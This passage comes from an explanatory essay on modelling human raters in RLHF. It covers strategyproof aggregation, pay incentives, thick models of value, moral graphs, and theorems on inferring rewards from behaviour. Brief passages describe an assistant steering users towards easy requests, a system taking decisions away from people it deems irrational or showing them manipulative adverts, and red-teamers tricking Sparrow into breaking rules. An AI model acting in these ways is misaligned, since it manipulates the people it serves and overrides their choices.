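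A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible total value, where k is the number of raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof rule for choosing among three or more options must always pick the same voter's favourite. (A version for rules that use chance also allows rules that only ever choose between two fixed options.) For example, if four raters have different favourites, each worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and they share a second choice worth 0.99 to everyone, then picking one rater's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives 3.96.

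To avoid most of this loss, they suggest taking the median of the raters' weights for each quality. If five raters give warmth weights of −1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the first can change −1 to −100 without moving the median. With enough data, raters gain little by lying, and with many raters the result approaches the best possible. But they have to assume that training can adjust each quality independently, which isn't true of styles A and B. A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If three raters slightly prefer replies without safety warnings and two badly need the warnings, the median favors leaving them out.

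There is little evidence that raters try to steer the models they train. Some have a possible motive, since 36% of the workers surveyed by AWU-CWA and TechEquity believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on surveys of resistance among employees in general, not raters. Raters who wanted to steer a model would also need some idea of what they were training. Mercor, for example, didn't tell Katya who the client was or what the project was for.

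### Ordinary users as raters

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two replies and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted when they asked their question, and they have no wage to maximise. But they have little reason to read both replies, and the company can't easily audit them or make them answer twice.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose taking the two replies from different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's reply with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with probability

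P(stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

If a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time (μ = 0.74), a user with attentiveness η = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. An algorithm can estimate η from a user's history and drop the least attentive users. This requires outside information about μ, because a 60% rate of picking the stronger model could come from attentive users comparing similar models or from careless users comparing very different ones. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen examples.

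The method was tested on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. Dropping the bottom 20% raised the trained model's win rate over the original model by 1 to 6 percentage points in four tests. When both replies came from the same model, filtering made no difference.

Every attentive user in the simulation followed the same reward model, so it couldn't test what happens when attentive people have different tastes. A real user who consistently preferred the weaker model's shorter replies would look careless, and the filter would remove them. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account, which would help if people with unusual tastes also asked unusual questions.

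### When payment displaces other motives

Audits, agreement bonuses and strategyproof rules are all designed for a rater who rationally maximises pay minus effort, or influence over the model, rather than the latent reward of the chosen reply. This assumption describes someone rushing through a queue better than the choice formula does, but it still leaves out interest in the task, a sense of fairness and what the economist Amartya Sen called commitment, which can lead people to act against their own interests.

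This matters because a bonus can weaken the other motives. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave 160 students 50 questions from an IQ test and a fixed fee for taking part. Students offered no bonus got about 28 right. Those offered a tenth of a shekel (about three US cents) per correct answer got only 23, while those offered one or three shekels got about 34. The audit model does not explain the drop with the smallest bonus, because in that model a bonus below the threshold has no effect.

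Psychologists disagree about how general the effect is. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that people who had expected a reward for an interesting task were less likely to continue it in their free time. Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce replied in 2001 that rewards increased people's motivation for dull tasks. If so, payment may displace little of raters' interest in the work when they find it repetitive, and more when they enjoy it. But these experiments mostly measured what people did after the rewards stopped, and raters usually stop working when they are no longer paid.

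Monitoring may also reduce effort. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), many people did less for a partner who required a minimum amount from them than for one who trusted them. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the experiment four times in 2012 and found the same reaction, but it was usually too weak to cancel out the benefit of control.

Experiments on Mechanical Turk are closer to rating work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that raising the pay per task, without rewarding quality, led people to complete more tasks but not to do them better. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) that bonuses for good work improved quality on some tasks, if the bonus was large enough to notice and trying harder produced better work.

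By that standard, bonuses should help when a rater can find a factual error by reading more closely, but much less when the rater lacks the expertise to recognise the error or when people disagree about what makes an answer good. None of these experiments compared chatbot replies. A developer could run one that does by randomly assigning raters to a flat hourly rate or an agreement bonus, then counting how often each group picks the longer reply when that reply contains a known mistake.

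## The case for modelling raters' reasons and values, not only their choices

A developer who models raters as seeking the most pay for the least effort still assumes that they maximise a single quantity. Some philosophers and AI researchers object to this simplification. They want developers to learn why a rater chose a reply, because two raters who make the same choice for different reasons may disagree about the next case.

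### Thin, broad and thick accounts of a person

In "Rationality", the opening chapter of his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Elster called a theory of rationality thin if it requires only consistency. A person's beliefs must be consistent with each other, as must their desires, and their actions must fit both. It doesn't matter where the beliefs and desires came from. A rater who believes that longer answers are always more accurate, and therefore always picks the longer one, is rational in this sense.

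Elster's broad theory also requires the beliefs and desires themselves to be rational. A rational belief needs good evidence, so the rater fails this requirement if they have never checked whether longer answers are more accurate. It is harder to say what makes a desire rational. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, observes that Elster normally uses the thin theory as a reference point and makes deliberately limited departures from it. Researchers who model raters' mistakes do much the same when they still treat the rater as a maximiser and correct for errors.

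The word "thick" has a different origin. In 1968 the philosopher Gilbert Ryle described two boys whose eyelids move in the same way, although one has a twitch and the other is winking at a friend. A thin description mentions only the movement, while a thick one explains what the boy was doing. RLHF usually records only a thin description, such as that the rater clicked on reply A. Philosophers also call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "healthy" do, and thin if it only evaluates, as "good" does.

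### What a single ranking leaves out

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, explained how economists can make selfishness true by definition. If a person chooses x over y, the economist says this reveals a preference for x and assigns x a higher utility, which is just a number recording that preference. Anyone who chooses consistently then maximises their own utility, even a "raving altruist". Sen called this a "remarkably mute theory" because it explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences by behaviour.

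Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment to describe what such a theory misses. A person who helps others out of sympathy feels worse when those others suffer, so helping can also serve the helper's own welfare. A person who acts from commitment does what they think is right, even if another choice would leave them better off. For example, a rater might enjoy a flattering reply but reject it because it would mislead people. That choice reflects the rater's view of what a chatbot should do rather than what they would enjoy.

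Sen complained that economists expect one preference ordering to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. The latent reward in RLHF has a similar problem. Developers may treat it as what raters like, what benefits users, what the company's instructions require, or whatever predicts a rater's next choice, though these can all differ.

*Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) recounts that the economist John Harsanyi had already modelled each person as having two preference orderings, one ethical and one subjective, but this didn't settle what to do when they conflict. Sen proposed that people also rank their rankings. For example, a rater might rank replies one way by personal enjoyment and another way by benefit to the user, and believe that the second ranking should be used for medical questions.

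In a later paper, *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, Sen added that people can reasonably follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others. This fits a rater who conscientiously applies a labelling guide they would have written differently.

### Judging one's own desires

The philosopher Charles Taylor developed a similar idea in *What is human agency?* (1985). He began with Harry Frankfurt's notion of a second-order desire, a desire to have, or not to have, some other desire. A smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes has one. Taylor then distinguished two ways of evaluating desires, which he called weak and strong evaluation.

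Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, illustrates the difference between weak and strong evaluation with someone eating ice cream on a beach. Choosing vanilla over strawberry is weak evaluation, because the person simply feels like vanilla. If they see a child drowning, they judge that saving the child is worth more than finishing the ice cream, and they want to be the sort of person who would act on that judgement. This is strong evaluation, because it treats some desires as more worthy than others.

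Meijer points out that people react differently depending on which of these evaluations changes. Nobody has to explain why they prefer strawberry today, but a person who stopped caring about drowning children couldn't simply dismiss the change. A rater can prefer short replies on Monday and long ones on Tuesday without anything having gone wrong. If the same rater stopped objecting to false medical claims, a developer should want to know why. A test that only checks whether raters repeat their choices can't distinguish these two changes.

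Taylor also believed that strong evaluations depend on standards independent of our desires, which is much more controversial. A developer can use the distinction without accepting this, as long as raters regard some of their choices as matters of taste and others as matters of principle.

### Values without a common measure

Even a rater who acts only on principle may have conflicting principles. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good.

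Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. If the two options were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would decide the choice. If the person still can't decide, the options were not equal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap. They draw on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang, who describes such options as "on a par".

People can still make some comparisons between values that have no common unit. In another of Chang's examples, people confidently rank Mozart above a talentless painter as a creative artist, although no unit measures both music and painting. Gaps in people's preferences arise in closer cases, where each option is much better in one respect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 as evidence that people have such gaps.

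### Preferences as evidence

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so developers should treat preferences as evidence of these and not as the target of training. They emphasise that people often have good reasons for the preferences they construct, whereas psychologists who study constructed preferences emphasise how the wording of a question can change the answer.

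They propose to model a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide.

1. The person judges each option by several separate standards, such as honesty and kindness.
2. The person combines these judgements into a ranking that suits the situation, and may leave some options unranked.
3. The person acts on the ranking.

Ordinary RLHF collects data only on the result of the third stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that people consciously go through all three stages every time, since habits can take over. They also accept that choices alone may reveal too little about the first two stages.

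To decide whether a reply is helpful, a rater has to work out what the user was trying to do and then judge whether the reply would help them do it. The same text can be helpful to one user and useless to another, so treating each value as a measurable feature of a reply, like its length, would oversimplify the first stage.

The question a rater thinks they are answering also matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. If most say yes, their answers are good evidence that they would enjoy it, but much weaker evidence that developers should build it, because copyright holders have a claim too.

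In most RLHF projects, raters answer narrow questions, such as how well a reply follows instructions or whether it is harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that these projects already train models to meet a standard for a role, even though developers describe the training as learning human preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose that the standard should be the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant wouldn't assume it knew a user's preferences. It would help the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know which option was best, and it could refuse to harm other people.

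Their argument applies mainly to advice that involves several serious values at once, and to assistants that help someone across many parts of their life. They don't object to single-number rewards for tasks like buying groceries, planning trips or checking maths homework, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or correctness against length.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) develops these ideas into a research programme. It uses "thick models of value" to mean any structured way of representing values that separates them from passing wants, addictions and social pressure, represents shared norms as well as individual goals, and applies people's values to new situations in a way they would endorse.

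Their examples show how a preference ranking can fail at this. A person who puts their career ahead of their relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. A social media company that wants to give people meaningful connection may measure connection by time spent scrolling, and so count compulsive scrolling as success. A user who asks an assistant for help with "healthy living" might want the energy to enjoy physical activity, while the assistant tries to improve their blood test results.

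Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without dictating what they say. They describe four kinds of constraint on what may count as a value or norm:

- It must have the right subject or form. For example, a developer could exclude "acquiring wealth" because people want wealth for the sake of something else.
- It must have a connection to real practice, such as a community that actually follows the norm.
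- It must serve some basic purpose, such as helping people with different interests live together.
- It must improve on another value or norm, for example by correcting something the other one overlooked.

In a draft statement, Edelman and Zhi Xuan suggest that thin models became dominant partly because votes, purchases and clicks were much easier to collect than information about people's shared values. They think language models could change this by interviewing people at scale. In their view, researchers could either add information about values and norms to existing utility functions or rebuild the theory from scratch.

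### One comparison under three models

Suppose a user writes that her mother has just learned she has heart failure, and asks how long people live with it. A rater has to choose between two replies. Reply A bluntly states that about half of patients die within five years. Reply B warmly says that treatments have improved, that many people live for years, and that a cardiologist can tell her more.

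Under a single scale, the choice implies an exchange rate between information and kindness. Suppose that raters put A 2 points ahead on informativeness and B 3 points ahead on kindness, and that 73% choose A overall. At β = 1, the overall gap is 1. If the latent reward is a weighted sum, then

2 × (weight of informativeness) − 3 × (weight of kindness) = 1

Weights of 1 on informativeness and 1/3 on kindness satisfy this, and so do weights of 2 and 1. A point of informativeness is worth three points of kindness with the first pair and two with the second. More comparisons would narrow down the rate, but whatever the rate is, enough kindness can make up for missing information. With weights of 1 and 1/3, for example, a reply that is 1 point less informative wins if it is more than 3 points kinder.

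A real reward model is more flexible than a weighted sum. Its input includes the user's question, so it can learn that kindness matters more when someone is frightened. But it still gives each reply a number, so any two replies are either ranked or exactly tied.

A simple partial ordering ranks one reply above another only if it is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one. Replies A and B are unranked because B is kinder and A is better on another quality. If we add a sympathetic opening sentence to A, the new version outranks the old one but remains unranked against B, as long as B is still kinder. This can't happen on a single scale, because if A and B had equal scores, any improvement to A would put it ahead of B.

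A rater making a role-based judgement first asks what a good adviser owes this person. She asked a direct question, so a good adviser would give her an honest estimate, but would do it gently, explain how much the outlook varies and check how much detail she wants. Reply A gives the honest estimate but does none of the rest, and B does roughly the reverse. A rater might still choose A, because B leaves her question unanswered, but the more useful judgement is that neither reply is good enough. The choice formula can't represent that judgement, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores, so its result stays the same if both fall by 10 points.

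Under the role-based judgement, B would instead be the better reply if the user had said only that she was scared and wanted to know how to support her mother. Edelman and colleagues suggest that when honesty conflicts with tact, people can sometimes find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the listener, that explains when each should come first. A rater who acts on that value could choose A for one daughter and B for the other without being inconsistent.

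### What would change in the labelling task

To collect this kind of information, a developer would need to ask raters for more than a click.

| Change to the task | What a rater might record about the two replies |
|---|---|
| Recorded reasons | "She asked how long, and B avoids the question" |
| Separate criteria | A is more informative, and B is kinder |
| A stated norm | Whether each reply gives an honest answer to what the user asked |
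| Permission not to rank | "I can't say that either is better overall" |

Recorded reasons would be the most direct evidence, but they may be unreliable. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, raters did not comment on 91% of the secret swaps between their chosen and rejected replies, and some praised the reply they had rejected. It would be safer to ask for reasons before or during the choice, and to check whether they predict what the rater does next.

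Ratings on separate criteria are easier to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an approach in which developers train a reward model for each value and choose different weights for different situations. Someone still has to set the weights, but doing so makes the trade-off explicit instead of leaving it implicit in thousands of raters' choices.

DeepMind tried a version of this in 2022 with a chatbot called Sparrow. Raters judged whether replies broke specific rules, such as a ban on pretending to be human, and also chose between replies in the usual way. When people tried to trick Sparrow, it broke the rules 8% of the time, about a third as often as the model it came from. This shows that developers can train on separate rules, but Sparrow also had other training, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed to the lower rate.

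Breaking a judgement into parts can also change the result. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues asked some people whether items had features that a rule prohibited, and others whether the items broke the rule. The first group's answers implied more violations than the second group reported. A developer who wants to know whether a reply violates a norm should therefore ask raters about the norm itself, since combining their answers about features may give a harsher verdict than they would give directly.

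A developer can easily let raters decline to rank a pair, but it is hard to use those responses in training. If the developer discards the unranked pairs, the reward model will still score both replies, and training will favour whichever happens to score higher. If the developer records a tie, the small improvement to A will break it. To preserve the gap, the developer would also have to change what happens after labelling, for instance by training the model to ask users which kind of answer they want.

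### A trial of moral graphs

Edelman and colleagues' main example of a thick model in use is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method that Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman published in 2024. They tested it on 500 Americans with three divisive questions, including how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to when choosing a response. For example, some people initially wanted ChatGPT to tell a girl not to have an abortion because the Bible forbids it. When they reflected, they said it mattered whether she had a chance to talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser in that situation by moving from one value to another. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph that shows which values people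 consider wisest in each context.

Edelman and colleagues report that 89% of participants agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is impressive for a question about abortion. But the trial didn't train a chatbot on the winning values, and people can consider a process fair even if it misrepresents them. The interviewer could also have suggested values that participants simply accepted, a risk that Edelman and colleagues raise about other methods that rely on conversations with AI. They describe work on thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

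### Can a utility function already do this?

Defenders of the single scale can reply that a utility function represents consistent choices whatever the motives behind them. If a rater puts honesty first when users ask direct questions and kindness first when they don't, a function that scores each reply in its context will reproduce every choice. A developer who wants to predict choices can then ignore the rater's reasons.

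This is correct as long as the rater can rank every pair. If they can't, a set of utility functions can still represent them, leaving a pair unranked when the functions disagree. But developers also need to predict choices on questions nobody has rated. Suppose two raters choose reply A for the daughter, one because she asked directly and the other because they think more information is always better. Another user then writes that he has heart failure and doesn't want to hear any statistics. The first rater would now prefer a gentle reply without numbers and the second would still prefer the blunt one, but developers couldn't predict this difference from the earlier choice, which was the same for both raters.

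A developer could also ask raters about the new case, and a large dataset will cover many such cases. The practical value of recording a reason therefore depends on how many extra comparisons it can replace. Neither *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* nor *Full-Stack Alignment* measures this.

More flexible utility functions also make it harder to predict new choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A function that values apples more highly explains this, but so does one that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to every other. A developer needs a further assumption to rule out the second function, and thick concepts could supply it. But reward models usually start as copies of language models, which have already learned a lot about how people use words like "honest" and "kind". They may generalise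 sensibly from choices alone, and this weakens the case for the extra labelling.

### Richer models are harder to test

A related objection is that richer models need more assumptions. Suppose half of raters prefer A to B. After we add the sympathetic sentence to A, 73% prefer the new version to the original, but only about half prefer it to B. With β = 1 throughout, the formula predicts that 73% should also prefer the new version to B, so this looks like a preferential gap.

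But a defender of the single scale can explain the same votes by saying that raters find similar replies easier to compare. If the new sentence is worth only 0.1, and β is 10 for near-identical replies and 1 for very different ones, the formula gives 73% in the first comparison and 52% in the second. To tell these explanations apart, a developer could let raters decline to choose and record how confident they are. A rater who declines because the values conflict should remain undecided after careful thought, whereas one who finds the comparison difficult should become more accurate with time or help.

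This shows that thick models can make testable predictions, but also that thin models with a few extra parameters are hard to refute. A fair test would use the same raters and budget for both models, then compare how well each predicts choices about new kinds of questions.

### Who chooses the vocabulary

Someone has to decide which values a thick model can represent. Edelman and colleagues say that they constrain only the form of values, as a grammar does, but constraining the form can also exclude some values. They class "follow Biblical teachings" as an ideological statement, although a devout participant may see obeying scripture as essential to living well. When the interview turns that participant's view into a concern for access to trusted mentors, it may have uncovered what they cared about most, or it may have translated a religious conviction into secular terms.

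Edelman and colleagues reply that preference methods also depend on a theory of value. Nobody can ask about every comparison, and a researcher who wants to know whether someone values integrity must already know to ask about truth versus kindness. This is a good reply to anyone who considers preferences neutral, but choosing which questions to ask has less influence than deciding which answers count as values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, though this leaves open who would organise the negotiation and what would happen if it failed.

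### Can others exploit incomplete preferences?

Some decision theorists argue that it is irrational to leave options unranked. Suppose an AI assistant has no preference between replies A and B, or between B and a version of A that contains an error. It starts with A and accepts a swap for B, since it doesn't prefer A. It then swaps B for the faulty version of A for the same reason, and ends up with a reply it considers worse than the one it started with. Philosophers call this a money pump, because someone could charge for each trade.

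Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer with an argument from Elliott Thornley, which Sami Petersen developed into a formal rule. An agent can protect itself by never choosing an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the assistant would refuse the faulty version. The rule works only if the assistant remembers its earlier options.

The objection is also less relevant to raters than to the systems they train, because a rater who declines to rank two replies isn't making a series of trades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that for AI systems, gaps in their preferences could even be useful. An assistant that compares its rewards across all situations has a reason to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Not ranking different situations against each other removes that reason. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this into large systems.

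### Do constitutions already supply a thick model?

Developers have already moved partly beyond modelling raters' choices by writing down the standards they want AI systems to meet. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text" and consider it inadequate because the text doesn't specify what a value is or how values relate to one another. They imagine a student asking a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful could support giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the concepts. If the chatbot chooses badly, developers may not know which principle it misread, and adding an instruction to fix the problem could have unexpected effects elsewhere.

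Edelman and colleagues contrast constitutions with law, which has precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties that depend on a person's role. But constitutions can have some of these features too. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which they cite, already separated fixed rules from defaults that users could change, and gave examples of good and bad replies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude goes further by giving reasons for its guidance and setting out which considerations should usually take priority.

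Documents like these supply norms, reasons and something like precedents, which are a substantial part of a thick model. A chatbot may still interpret them inconsistently, but a formal structure would have the same problem, because someone or something would still have to judge whether a particular reply was respectful. The documents also express the developer's values more than the raters'. The extra detail can also be lost at the last step of training, when an AI grader reads several pages about honesty and kindness and then combines both values into a single score, such as 7 out of 10.

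## Can choices alone separate a mistake from a value?

Suppose a rater has compared 1,000 pairs of replies and picked the longer reply every time. The rater may value length and choose well, or may value accuracy and wrongly take length as a sign of it. A third, absurd explanation is that the rater dislikes long replies and reliably picks whichever option they like less. All three fit the record perfectly, but the developer should aim for longer replies in the first case, more accurate ones in the second and shorter ones in the third.

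The choice formula alone can't rule out the absurd explanation that people tend to choose what they value less. Its predictions depend only on β multiplied by the reward gap, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. Developers avoid the problem by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they value more. This assumption is very reasonable, but developers can't learn it from the choices alone.

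### Any behaviour fits any values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner. The reward assigns a value to each action in each situation, and the planner, which includes all the person's biases and limitations, turns the reward into behaviour. They give the observer the large advantage of knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation.

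For any reward, there is a planner that ignores that reward and produces the observed behaviour anyway, so an observer can't exclude any reward, even with more observations. An AI system can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either, because whatever it does, its loss will be at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward that fits the observations.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to argue that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, does not overcome this result, though it usually overcomes results like it. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Three ridiculous explanations are among the simplest by this measure.

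| Planner | Reward | What it implies about our rater |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | Has no values and picks longer replies by reflex |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants only to make exactly the choices they make |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates every choice they make and makes it anyway |

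Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. Each of these three explanations needs only that program and a few extra lines. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which any chosen explanation is short.) A realistic explanation needs much more. For example, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle disputed questions about rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that realistic explanations are probably longer, but this is a conjecture, which they don't prove.

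They do prove that an explanation and its mirror image, with both the planner and the reward reversed, have programs of similar length. This alone doesn't defeat Occam's razor, because a standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program. If the instruction to reverse everything took ten bits, the ordinary version would be about a thousand times more probable. But if realistic explanations are thousands of bits longer than the three ridiculous ones, the ridiculous ones would be overwhelmingly more probable. The argument therefore relies heavily on the conjecture, which is plausible because nobody has found a simple procedure for deriving people's values from their behaviour.

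### Assumptions that observation can't supply

People judge one another's values and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. The assumption that β is positive is a simple example.

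One of their illustrations is a poker game in which Alice holds a very strong hand and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls the bet. If she wants money, she has probably reasoned from the cards that Bob's hand is weaker. If she is attracted to Bob and wants to flatter him by losing, she has probably reasoned from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She calls in both cases, but we could tell them apart if we knew whether she was thinking about the cards or about Bob's manner. We could also watch how she plays when she knows Bob's hand, but to interpret that, we would have to assume that she wants the same thing in both games and understands how each will end.

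*Anchoring vs taste a model* gives a simpler case. Someone watches a film scene in which a wheel lands on either £0.01 or £100, then offers £1 for a chocolate bar after the low number or £3 after the high one. Another scene shows whether the bar contains nuts, and the same person offers £1 if it doesn't or £3 if it does. The pattern is the same, but most of us would call the first a bias and the second a preference.

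To justify this, *Anchoring vs taste a model* divides the person's thinking into a part that describes the chocolate bar and a part that puts a price on it. The description includes the nuts but not the wheel, even though the wheel affects the price. The normative assumption is that anything left out of the description is irrelevant to the person's values. If a rater would describe their task as finding the most accurate reply, but length also affects their choice, the same assumption would classify the effect of length as a bias.

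Many people would accept that assumption. *Normative assumptions regret* points out that almost everyone considers the influence of irrelevant numbers a bias rather than a value. *Three anchorings* takes such agreement as a sign that people have similar mental models of one another, which researchers might be able to use. This is promising for clear cases but less helpful for answer length, since reasonable people disagree about how thorough an answer should be.

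A developer can assume too much rationality or too little. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a system treating all choices as rational could show people manipulative adverts and then conclude from the sales that they love the product. But a system confident that people are irrational has a reason to take decisions away from them.

### When a small error in the model stays small

In practice, every developer starts with assumptions. Chan and colleagues, for example, could correct for their simulated people's biases because they had chosen those biases themselves. The more practical question is whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct reward. Most of the theory on this comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behavior over a series of steps.

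Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as turning a steering wheel. For any assumed model of human behaviour and any set of observed actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as we like but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the maximum that the range of possible rewards allows.

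Hong and colleagues' example can be restated with a person who picks numbers between 0 and 1. This person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny range next to 1. The range is so narrow that they almost never pick from it, so a model without this quirk predicts their behaviour almost perfectly. But if an observer sees only one choice and that choice is 1, they will infer that the person likes high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice because it requires the quirk to be exactly where the observer happens to look.

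The encouraging theorem gives an upper limit on the average error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The divergence measures how badly the assumed model predicts the person's behaviour, averaged over the situations the person encounters. If someone picks the better of two options 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%, the divergence is about 0.08. If the model predicts 75%, it is about 0.001. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error, so a more accurate model of the person provably gives a tighter limit.

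The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Under this condition, an action may become more likely and then less likely as one part of the reward increases, but once its probability starts to fall, it can't rise again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate has become even better. "Strong" means the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards by at least c everywhere. When c is small, quite different rewards produce similar behaviour, which makes the limit weaker.

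Hong and colleagues found a simple exception to this natural-sounding assumption in a three-by-three grid. Going up is the best move when the unknown reward is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between, so the theorem doesn't apply.

They also tested whether small errors in modelling people cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In three simulated grids, people chose between a nearby safe prize and a larger, more distant one whose value the algorithm had to infer. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, the algorithm had to infer the landing pad's position from simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, small differences between modelled and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

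To test real behaviour, they recorded ten people playing the landing game and trained a model to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching a pad that was off to one side. The algorithm's estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers gradually moved its assumptions from near-perfect play towards the imitation. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The values behind a choice between two chatbot replies have many more dimensions, so a wrong model can fail in many more ways.

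### When a small error becomes a large one

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) ask which errors in the model of a person's choices leave the best course of action unchanged. An algorithm that assumes noisy rationality will infer a reward with the right best behaviour as long as the person has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. An algorithm that assumes perfect choices loses this guarantee if the person deviates from that assumption in any way.

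The noisily rational model is less robust if the reward must also rank all other behaviours correctly. It then tolerates only a wrong β, provided β is constant. If the observer is wrong about how the person discounts the future or how actions lead to outcomes, none of the standard models guarantees that the reward will identify even the best behaviour. But this test requires an exact match, so it counts a tiny error as a failure.

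In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large errors in the inferred reward can be. On their scale, two rewards are 0 apart if they rank all ways of behaving identically, 1 apart if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 apart if they are unrelated. They find that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate can produce a distance of 0.5.

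Suppose someone can go straight to a destination or stop somewhere on the way. We can turn any reward for these journeys into a second one by adding 90 points for reaching the stop and subtracting 100 points for the next step. If the person has a discount rate of 0.9, meaning they value each later step at 0.9 times the one before, the subtraction counts as 90 points when they set out. The two changes then cancel out, so the person behaves identically under both rewards. At a discount rate of 0.95, the subtraction counts as 95 points, so stopping becomes 5 points worse and the direct route may become better. If the two rates were 0.9 and 0.901, changes fifty times as large would have the same effect.

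An error about the environment can be even more misleading. Suppose someone trying to walk right on slippery ground is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One reward gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another takes away 1 point for going straight and gives 2 points for either diagonal. Both average 1 point, so we can't infer from this person's behaviour which reward they have. On dry ground, where the person always goes straight, walking right earns 1 point under the first reward and loses 1 point under the second.

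These results rest on different assumptions from those of Hong and colleagues, whose conclusions seem to contradict them. Hong and colleagues prove that a wrong discount rate changes behaviour by at most an amount proportional to the error, and they combine this with their encouraging theorem to bound the reward error.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Which error counts as large | The numbers that define the reward are far off | The reward ranks ways of behaving differently |
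| Which rewards are possible | Only those that can be identified uniquely | Any reward, unless we have reason to exclude some |
| What the guarantee covers | The average over records the person might produce | The worst case over possible rewards |

In the journey example, two rewards produce exactly the same behaviour. Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that only one reward fits the data best, and c cannot be positive if two rewards produce the same behaviour. Both sets of theorems can therefore be true.

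The limit that Hong and colleagues prove for discounting can also be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.95, the limit is a divergence of 80. That is too high to be reassuring in practice, since predicting 88% instead of 73% gives a divergence of only 0.08.

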